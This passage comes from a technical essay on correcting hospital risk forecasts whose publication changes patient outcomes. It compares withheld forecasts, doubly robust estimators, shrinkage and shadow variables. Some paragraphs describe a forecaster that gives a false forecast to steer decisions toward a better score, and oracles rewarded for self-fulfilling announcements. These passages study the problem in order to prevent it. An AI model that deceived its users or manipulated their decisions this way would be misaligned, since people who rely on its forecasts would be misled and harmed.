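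A trial is a better source for the effect of warnings. If one had shown that warnings cut high-risk events by 38.6%, the hospital could divide 12.9% by 0.614 to get an event rate of 21% without warnings. The standard error would be 0.8 points if the 38.6% were exact. But if the trial's confidence interval ran from 25% to 50%, the answer could be from 17% to 26%, and more published outcomes would not narrow that range. The effect can also fade. If staff tired of the warnings and stopped responding, the published event rate would rise to 21%, and the same correction would wrongly give 34%.

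The Scottish rule of taking the higher of the old and refitted scores is a crude correction that needs no estimate of the effect. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues, who include some of the rule's designers, now consider it unsuitable for repeated use. If every update takes the higher score, the score for a given kind of patient can rise but never fall, so overestimates accumulate.

Much of the research on performative prediction aims to predict outcomes after publication, which is a different target from the one here, so its methods are easy to misapply. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes two such goals: a stable model, which would not change if retrained on its own results, and an optimal model, which has the lowest error on the outcomes it produces. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated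 and 10% with full treatment. A stable score might settle at 30%, which would prompt milder treatment than the patient needs.

### Varying the published forecast

The hospital could also make small random changes to the forecasts it publishes and see how outcomes respond. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proposes recording each published forecast and training a second model to predict the outcome from the patient's features and the forecast.

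Without random changes to the forecasts, this generally fails, because patients with the same features always get the same forecast, so the effect of the forecast can't be separated from the effect of the features. In a simulation based on census data, with 200,000 training cases, the second model attributed the whole outcome to the forecast. When the forecaster changed, it did worse than a model that ignored forecasts. Adding random noise to the published forecasts fixed this, and with that much data a little noise was enough.

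The noise shows what happens under forecasts close to the published ones, but not what happens without a forecast. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) faced this problem in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, where they wanted to know how the predictions of a model inside a search engine would have changed if it had never published any. Ideally, they would have switched the model off occasionally, but in a large system it may be unclear what the other programs should do without it. They therefore proposed adding noise to its predictions and measuring the effect on later ones. This method shows how the effect differs between forecasts but not its overall level, which they set by assuming that the average effect is zero. For the hospital, that would mean assuming that warnings prevent nothing on average.

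To get further, the hospital has to extrapolate. Suppose the risk falls in a straight line as the published forecast rises, and a forecast of 0% has the same effect as no forecast. The line for high-risk patients then falls by 0.386 points for each point of forecast, and following it from 21% down to 0% raises the risk from 12.9% to 21%. By Wager and colleagues' formula, the variance of the estimated slope is

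natural variance of the outcome / (number of cases × variance of the noise).

With 5,000 patients and noise spread evenly between −5 and +5 points, the extrapolated risk has a standard error of 3.5 points, which is lower than withholding 1% of forecasts would give. With noise of at most 2 points, the standard error is 8.6 points, which is higher. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) describes the same trade-off: more noise improves the measurement but makes the published predictions less accurate.

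The method's weak point is its assumption of a straight line. If staff respond fully to every forecast above 15%, as in the earlier example, moving a forecast of 21% by up to 5 points doesn't change what they do. The slope is then zero, and the method gives a risk of 12.9%, the same misleading figure as retraining on published outcomes. Publishing a forecast of 0% also differs from showing no forecast, because staff would take the 0% to mean that the patient is safe. Going from a forecast for everyone to none is about as large a change as possible, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* found that errors grow with the distance between the old forecasts and the new ones. It recommends moving in small steps.

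Noise is also not necessarily less harmful to patients than withholding forecasts. If the response is linear, the benefit from forecasts that are too high cancels the harm from those that are too low. But if harm grows with the square of the error, and an error of 8.1 points causes 405 events, the 5-point noise would cause about 50 extra events a year, compared with 4 from withholding 1% of high-risk forecasts.

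The same paper identifies two situations in which the effect can be estimated without added noise. In the first, the forecaster's formula is more complicated than the true relation between features and risk, so its irregularities act like noise. In the second, the forecast has only a few possible values, as with an alert that appears above 15%. Patients at 14.9% and 15.1% are nearly alike, so a jump in event rates between them measures the alert's effect. Without further assumptions, this estimate holds only near 15% and is little help for patients at 21%.

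Later researchers have tried to learn less than the full causal effect. According to the review *Performative Prediction* (2023), Kim and Perdomo used data from a randomised predictor to learn a model of the response that is good enough for a particular later use.

Most of these methods also assume that one patient's forecast doesn't affect another patient's outcome. This assumption can fail on a busy ward, where a nurse who answers one warning has less time for other patients. Withholding forecasts has the same problem, because patients without a forecast share nurses with the 99% who have one.

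### Forecasts for each possible action

The hospital could publish two numbers for each patient, the risk with the drug and the risk without it. For high-risk patients these are 9.7% and 25.9%. The forecast may change who gets the drug, but if that is its only effect on the outcome, it cannot make either number wrong.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call such a target forecast-invariant. They illustrate it with Covid-19. A forecast of many infections may prove false because people respond with social distancing, and a forecast of few may prove false because they don't distance. The conditional forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" remains true whatever people do. Boeken et al. prove that if a forecaster knows only which variables influence which, a correct forecast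 is guaranteed to exist only when the action separates the forecast from the outcome, as distancing does here.

The hospital needs to record the action and the outcome for every patient. Retraining then no longer makes the forecasts swing up and down, because the rates in next year's records will again be 9.7% with the drug and 25.9% without it, however many patients had it. To recover f, the hospital weights the two rates by their proportions in usual care, which gives 0.7 × 25.9% + 0.3 × 9.7% = 21%. If it knew those proportions exactly, the standard error after a year would be about 1 percentage point. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug might not need f, since the benefit of prescribing it is the difference between the two rates.

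Hidden reasons for treatment bias these forecasts just as they bias reweighting. Unrecorded responses to a warning are also a problem. For example, if a warning also leads nurses to check on the patient more often, patients who don't get the drug do better than they would have without a warning. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that medical responses are often too varied to record. They add that if doctors always treat a certain kind of patient, the records cannot show how such patients fare untreated.

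A forecaster that anticipates its influence on the decision can also lie to improve its score. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapt, a good result has a 50% chance under action A and a 25% chance under action B, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker picks A, and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it instead forecasts 20% for A and an honest 25% for B, the decision-maker picks B, and the expected error falls to 0.19. The lie about A goes undetected because nobody tries A. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent such manipulation in general, and that some situations reward a false forecast even for the action that is taken.

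They describe several remedies. The forecaster's owner can reward it for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. The owner can also subtract an estimate of the outcome's unavoidable randomness from the error, so that the forecaster gains nothing by steering people towards predictable actions. This requires at least two outcomes for each action. A third option is to divide each score by the probability of the action taken. None of these remedies can check a forecast for an action that nobody ever takes. The problem arises only when a forecaster can gain by influencing decisions, so it doesn't affect a model that the hospital fits to last year's records, which cannot change what doctors did.

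### Shadow variables

*Efficient Causal Decision Making with One-sided Feedback* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals directly with hidden reasons for past decisions. Its main example is a bank that learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and whose staff may have rejected some applicants for reasons nobody recorded. Similarly, the hospital learns how patients fare without a monitoring visit only from those who had no visit.

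Their method needs a shadow variable. This is something that is related to the outcome but, among people with the same outcome and the same other recorded features, is unrelated to the decision. Suppose a laboratory tests all 5,000 high-risk patients for a blood marker and never shows staff the results. Among the 1,000 patients without a visit, the marker is present in 60% of those who have the event and 20% of those who don't. Among all 5,000, it is present in 28.4%. If F is the share of all these patients who would have the event without a visit, then

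0.6F + 0.2(1 − F) = 0.284,

which gives F = 21%. Reweighting the same patients gave 14.3%.

The standard error is about 3.2 points. That is as precise as withholding roughly 165 high-risk forecasts, but less precise than reweighting when reweighting is valid. A weaker marker, present in 25% and 20% of the two groups instead of 60% and 20%, would be much less useful because small errors in those percentages would cause large errors in the estimate. Chu and colleagues extend the idea to many features and continuous outcomes, derive the lowest variance that such an estimate can have, and give estimators that reach it in large samples.

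Finding a valid shadow variable is hard. Keeping the marker from staff isn't enough, because patients who look ill may still be more likely to have it. Suppose that among patients who would not have the event, the marker is present in 30% of those who look ill and 12% of those who look well. The same calculation then gives 31.5%, further from the truth than the estimate it was meant to correct. Chu and colleagues suggest age as a shadow variable in hiring, since fair recruiters should ignore it even if it is related to performance, but this works only where recruiters do ignore it. Where doctors would give some patients the same treatment even without a warning, the method, like reweighting, estimates the risk without treatment instead of the risk under usual care.

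### How soon withheld cases would reveal an error

A small withheld sample can test any of these estimates because it shows the event rate they are meant to reproduce. The table shows how long the hospital would need, at p = 1% and with 80% power, to detect each of the following errors about its high-risk patients.

| Method | What is wrong | Estimate of the 21% risk | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
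| Subtracting the effect | Staff no longer respond to warnings | 34% | 1.5 |
| Shadow variable | The marker is linked to looking ill | 31.5% | 3 |
| Varying the forecast | Staff respond to everything above 15% | 12.9% | 5 |
| Reweighting | Doctors' judgement is unrecorded | 14.3% | 6 |
| Reweighting | Usual care includes the drug | 25.9% | 12 |
| Forecasts for each action | The hospital thinks usual care gives the drug to 50%, not 30% | 17.8% | 25 |

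Withholding 1% of forecasts would therefore reveal large errors within a few years but might miss smaller ones for decades. The hospital can find some of these errors much sooner by checking the assumption directly. Doctors would give the drug to about 15 of the 50 high-risk patients whose forecasts the hospital withholds in a year, which is usually enough to show that the share treated is not one half. This check is faster because the hospital doesn't have to wait for outcomes and because treatment is more common than the event. Doctors' judgement is harder to check this way when the hospital has no record of what they noticed.

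## Combining withheld and published outcomes

At a withholding rate of 1%, the hospital has 1,000 withheld outcomes a year and 99,000 published ones. It can use the published ones to make its estimates more precise. A method that keeps the forecasts' influence out of the result cuts the variance of the estimated average risk by only about 8%. Averaging the two kinds of outcome can cut the squared error by 44%, but the result then includes some of that influence. The error falls that much only if the hospital already knows roughly how much its warnings change the event rate.

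### Correcting a model's average error

Suppose the hospital fits a model, m(x), to published outcomes. The model gives low-risk patients a risk of 0.9% and high-risk patients 12.9%, so its average forecast for all 100,000 patients is 1.5%. Among withheld patients, the event rate is on average 0.5 percentage points higher than the model's forecasts. Adding this difference to 1.5% gives an estimate of 2%.

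With I marking withheld cases and Y marking events, as before, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ [ m(x) + I(Y − m(x))/p ].

For patients of kind x, the average contribution is

m(x) + p × (f(x) − m(x))/p = f(x).

The model's predictions cancel out, so the estimate is right on average however bad the model is. If m gave everyone a 50% risk, the average correction would be −48 points and the estimate would still centre on 2%. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the withholding probability is correct. The hospital chose the withholding probability p itself, so it doesn't have to trust the model. The fixed baseline that Jeunen and Gupta subtract is the simplest case, in which m(x) is the same number for every patient.

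The quality of the model still affects the precision. Apart from a much smaller term for the average forecast, the variance is

[ average of f(x)(1 − f(x)) + variance of f(x) − m(x) ] / n.

The first term, 0.0177 in the hospital, is the variance due to chance in each patient's outcome, and no model can reduce it. The second term is 0.0003 with this model and would be 0.0019, the variance of f(x), without one. The model thus reduces the total variance from 0.0196 to 0.0180, or by 8%, and the standard error from 0.44 points to 0.42. A perfect model would reduce the variance by 9.7%. The hospital could get the same 8% reduction by withholding about 90 more forecasts a year. The model doesn't reduce the variance for the high-risk patients alone, because it gives them all the same forecast.

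### Prediction-powered inference

Since 2023, researchers have developed this estimator under the name prediction-powered inference. They mostly use it where predictions are easy to produce and true labels are hard to get, as when people have to grade a language model's answers. Song, Kluger and colleagues note in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) that survey statisticians already knew the basic version as the difference estimator. The basic version assumes that every case has the same chance of being labelled, so a hospital with unequal withholding rates also needs the importance weights.

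*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that predictions reduce the number of labels needed by about R², the share of the outcome's variance that they explain. In one example, a model that identified pancreas cells almost perfectly cut the labels needed from 785 to 306. For blood pressure, which is harder to predict, the best model cut them from 187 to 142. The third example resembles the hospital case. Only 1.8% of the skin images in a large collection showed melanoma, and the best model cut the labels needed from 1,334 to 1,296, or 3%. That model ranked a melanoma above a harmless image 83% of the time, but even a good ranking explains little of the variance in a rare yes-or-no outcome.

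The best-known extension multiplies the predictions by a number λ. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased. The hospital's best λ is about 1.67, which increases the 12-point difference between the model's two forecasts to the true difference of 20 points. Using this λ would raise the saving from 8% to the full 9.7%.

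But the hospital has to estimate λ from its withheld cases, and Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that this can make the result worse than ignoring the predictions. For normally distributed data, and a version of the method that splits the n labelled cases in two, the predictions help only if their correlation with outcomes exceeds 1/√(n/2 − 2). The hospital's correlation of 0.31 would meet this condition with 25 cases. For events as rare as the hospital's, though, the same kind of calculation gives a minimum of roughly 200. Even with 1,000 cases, the error from estimating λ roughly cancels the benefit, so the hospital may as well leave λ at 1.

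Other extensions choose a separate λ for each group of patients, or replace λ with a flexible function. Analysts who have no separate data for training the model can use cross-fitting, in which they fit the model to part of the labelled sample, correct it on the rest, and then swap the parts. Without this step, the model matches the labelled cases too closely and its errors look smaller than they are. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports a simulation with 200 labelled cases in which 95% intervals contained the true value 87% of the time without cross-fitting and 94% with it. When Song and colleagues, using data on house prices, trained the model partly on the 1,000 houses they used for the correction, some of their 90% intervals contained the true value only about half the time. The hospital avoids the problem if it fits m to published outcomes only.

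### Learning only the gap between g and f

The doubly robust estimate is an average, but a nurse needs a forecast for each patient. The hospital could keep its published-data model, which estimates g(x), and use the withheld cases only to learn how f(x) differs from it. A simple form for the correction is

log-odds of f(x) = a + b × log-odds of g(x),

where the log-odds of a risk r is the logarithm of r/(1 − r). With a = 0.91 and b = 1.17, this turns 0.9% into 1% and 12.9% into 21%.

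A model with d coefficients fitted to n cases loses about d/(2n) on the logarithmic score, so fitting two numbers takes a tenth as many cases as fitting 20 coefficients for the same loss. The table adds this loss to the permanent loss from a correction that doesn't fit. For comparison, knowing which patients are high-risk improves the score by 0.019.

| Model | Loss after 1,000 withheld cases | Loss after 5,000 |
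|---|---|---|
| Published-data model, uncorrected | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Corrected with a only (b fixed at 1) | 0.0010 | 0.0006 |
| Corrected with a and b | 0.0010 | 0.0002 |
| New model with 20 coefficients | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |

A new model needs about 7,600 withheld cases to outperform the uncorrected one, while the correction with a and b needs about 760. The correction with a alone can never be exactly right here, because warnings reduce low and high risks by different proportions. Its estimates settle at 1.2% for low-risk patients and 16.8% for high-risk ones.

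More complicated gaps cause larger errors. Suppose half of the high-risk patients have a treatable infection, and their risk is 29.1% without a warning and 12.9% with one. The other half have a 12.9% risk either way. The published-data model predicts 12.9% for both halves, so any correction based on that figure moves both to 21%, which is 8.1 points too low for the infected patients and 8.1 points too high for the others. The hospital could add a term for infection, but it would need about 190 withheld high-risk cases to detect the difference between the halves, and collecting them would take nearly four years.

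If staff act only on forecasts above a threshold, their response can reverse the order of patients' risks. With a threshold of 15%, a patient with a 14% risk keeps that risk, while one with a 21% risk ends up at 12.9%. The published-data model then ranks the second patient as safer, and no correction that always increases with g(x) can restore the original order. The hospital should therefore include the stored forecast in the correction, since staff responded to that forecast.

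Shan, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Exchangeability*, measured how much such a method gains from restricting the form of the gap. They combined a simulated randomised trial with outside records of untreated patients (external controls) and used seven parameters to describe how the two populations differed. When the trial supplied 5% of the data and all seven parameters were unknown, the outside records didn't improve the estimate of untreated patients' average outcome. Fixing three of the four parameters in the part of the model that involves outcomes cut the estimate's variance by 53%, and fixing all seven cut it by 95%. The hospital's published data likewise help only to the extent that the hospital knows, or is willing to assume, what the gap looks like.

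### Averaging the two estimates

Shrinkage accepts some bias in return for less noise. The hospital takes the event rate among withheld patients, which is unbiased but noisy, and averages it with the published rate, which is precise but too low. If the published rate gets a weight of w, the mean squared error is

(1 − w)²V + w²(v + ε²),

where V and v are the variances of the withheld and published rates and ε is the bias of the published one. Zhang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, derive the best weight:

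w = V / (ε² + V + v).

In percentage points, the hospital has V = 0.196, v = 0.0015 and ε = −0.5, so the best weight w is 0.44. Combining the outcomes lowers the root-mean-square error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 0.44 points to 0.33, as if the hospital had withheld almost 1,800 forecasts instead of 1,000. The gain shrinks as the hospital withholds more forecasts, and with 10,000 withheld, w is 0.07 and the error hardly changes.

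The formula requires the size of the bias, which is what the hospital is trying to find out. If it knew that warnings lowered the rate by 0.5 points, it could add 0.5 to the published rate and get an answer accurate to 0.04 points. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, point out that estimating the bias is at least as hard as estimating the target if the two estimates are independent. The hospital's only direct evidence about the bias is the difference between its two rates, which has a standard error of 0.44 points, nearly as large as the bias.

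They also show that no way of combining the estimates beats the unbiased estimate at every bias. They recommend plotting the error against the bias to find the bias threshold, beyond which combining gives a larger error than the unbiased estimate alone. If the hospital puts the observed difference into the formula for w, its error is 0.41 points instead of 0.33, so it keeps only about a third of the gain from combining. The bias threshold is then about 0.65 points. If warnings lowered the average risk by one point, the combined estimate would have an error of 0.49 points, which is larger than the error from the withheld cases alone.

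Zhang and colleagues study how companies can use an archive of past experiments to learn about a new product change. They propose three practical methods. The first estimates a separate bias for each past experiment, and the second estimates a single bias for all of them. Both set aside part of the data to choose the weights. The third pools all the results by sample size, unless the past results differ significantly from the new one, in which case it uses only the new one. In simulations with up to 80 past experiments, all three methods were more accurate than the new experiment alone when the biases were small and similar and there were enough past experiments. When the average bias was large, the first two were much less accurate than the new experiment alone, while the third was about as accurate.

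The third method would do badly at the hospital, although it sounds the safest. One year of withheld cases gives the test only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference, so in four years out of five the method would include the published data and give them 99% of the weight. The resulting error is 0.54 points, compared with 0.44 for the withheld cases alone. The biases would not cancel across wards, as they sometimes can in a company's archive, because the hospital's warnings push the published rates on every ward in the same direction.

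Shan and colleagues also use shrinkage, to protect against errors in their model of the outside patients. The further the combined estimate is from the trial-only estimate, the closer its weight is to zero. In large samples, the result is never less precise than the trial-only estimate. When they deliberately used a wrong model, the 95% intervals for untreated patients contained the truth 3% of the time without shrinkage and 94% of the time with it.

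The gains depended on extra information. In the main simulation, with 500 people in the trial and 1,000 outside it, the unprotected method had 8% to 35% less variance than the trial alone, but it was given the true size of the shift in outcomes. A competing method, which like the doubly robust estimator uses outside data only to build a prediction model, was unbiased and reduced variance by at most 2%. On real data from a job-training trial, shrinkage barely reduced the standard deviation of the estimated effect (from 0.702 to 0.701). Adding a separate validation sample to estimate the shift reduced it to 0.648.

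Their protection works against biases that are large compared with the standard error, and the hospital's is only about as large as the standard error. With the settings in the paper, the rule would typically give the hospital's published rate a weight of about 0.96. They acknowledge that no rule based on the observed difference can detect such a small bias. Their remedy is to assume a limit on the bias, widen the interval to allow for it, and report the results for several limits. For the hospital, a typical year would give:

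| Assumed limit on the bias | Weight on published rate | Estimate and 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.50% ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 points | 0.75 | 1.62% ± 0.37 |
| 0.5 points | 0.44 | 1.78% ± 0.63 |
| 1 point | 0.16 | 1.92% ± 0.79 |
| No limit | 0 | 2.00% ± 0.87 |

The first two ranges exclude the true value of 2% because the real bias is larger than the limit used to calculate them. With a limit of 0.5 points, the margin is about a quarter narrower than with the withheld cases alone, which is a more realistic measure of the gain from borrowing.

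### How the forecast's influence returns

A weight of 0.44 on the published rate brings 44% of the warnings' effect back into the estimate. For the high-risk patients alone, the best weight is 0.34, which lowers the error from 5.8 points to 4.7 but moves the centre of the estimate from 21% to 18.3%. If staff respond only to forecasts above 15%, the combined estimate falls below that threshold about one year in five, compared with one in seven for the estimate from withheld cases alone. High-risk patients would therefore go without a response in more years, even though the average error is smaller.

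The best weight on the published rate also rises as withholding becomes rarer. At p = 0.1% it is 0.89, so a hospital that withholds very few forecasts and relies on shrinkage is close to retraining on published outcomes.

Training a powerful oracle partly on published outcomes again rewards it for influencing people. In the 26-company experiment, an oracle trained only on erased episodes predicts 6 for the company with a natural profit of 6. If published episodes had 44% of the weight in its training error, the prediction with the lowest total error would be 6.5, because a higher announcement partly fulfils itself. A smaller weight would reduce the reward for influencing people, but the safety of a counterfactual oracle depends on removing that reward entirely.

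With the doubly robust correction, a forecaster that steered published outcomes could make m less accurate, and so make the estimate noisier, but it couldn't shift the estimate's average. A learned correction removes the forecaster's influence only as far as the correction's form fits the gap.

### Choosing a method and checking it

The hospital should use the doubly robust estimate to track the average risk, since it adds no bias, though it gains little. A correction with one or two numbers is a better starting point for individual forecasts, and the hospital can add terms as withheld events accumulate. A system that might learn to manipulate its readers should get no training signal from published outcomes.

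Shrinkage is most useful for patients whom warnings barely affect. Suppose the hospital borrows published outcomes only for its low-risk patients, whose bias is about 0.1 points. The best weight on those outcomes is 0.9, which reduces the error in the low-risk estimate from 0.32 points to 0.10. The error in the overall average is then 0.30 points, lower than the 0.33 from averaging everything, and the high-risk estimate still uses only withheld cases. This choice is also fairly safe, because even if the low-risk bias were 0.3 points, the overall error would be 0.39, still slightly below the 0.42 from withheld cases alone.

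Whichever method it uses, the hospital should compare the recorded features of patients whose forecasts were withheld with those of patients whose forecasts were published. Differences too large for chance mean that the draw has failed or that staff have interfered with it. This check can miss interference based on something nobody recorded, and a better model doesn't correct the resulting bias. In the earlier example of doctors who look up forecasts for the sicker half of the withheld high-risk patients, the remaining cases give a misleading 12% with or without a model. Similarly, when the chance of a house having a label depended on the price itself, every method Song and colleagues tried on their house-price data was biased, including the one that used only labelled houses.

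They also advise reporting the estimate from labelled cases alone next to the combined one. If the combined estimate has a narrower interval, the predictions carried some information, but the model may still be inaccurate.

A learned correction needs testing on newer withheld cases that were not used to fit it, in groups the hospital chose beforehand. The testing has to continue because the correction, like a trial's estimate of the warnings' effect, becomes inaccurate when staff change how they respond to the warnings.
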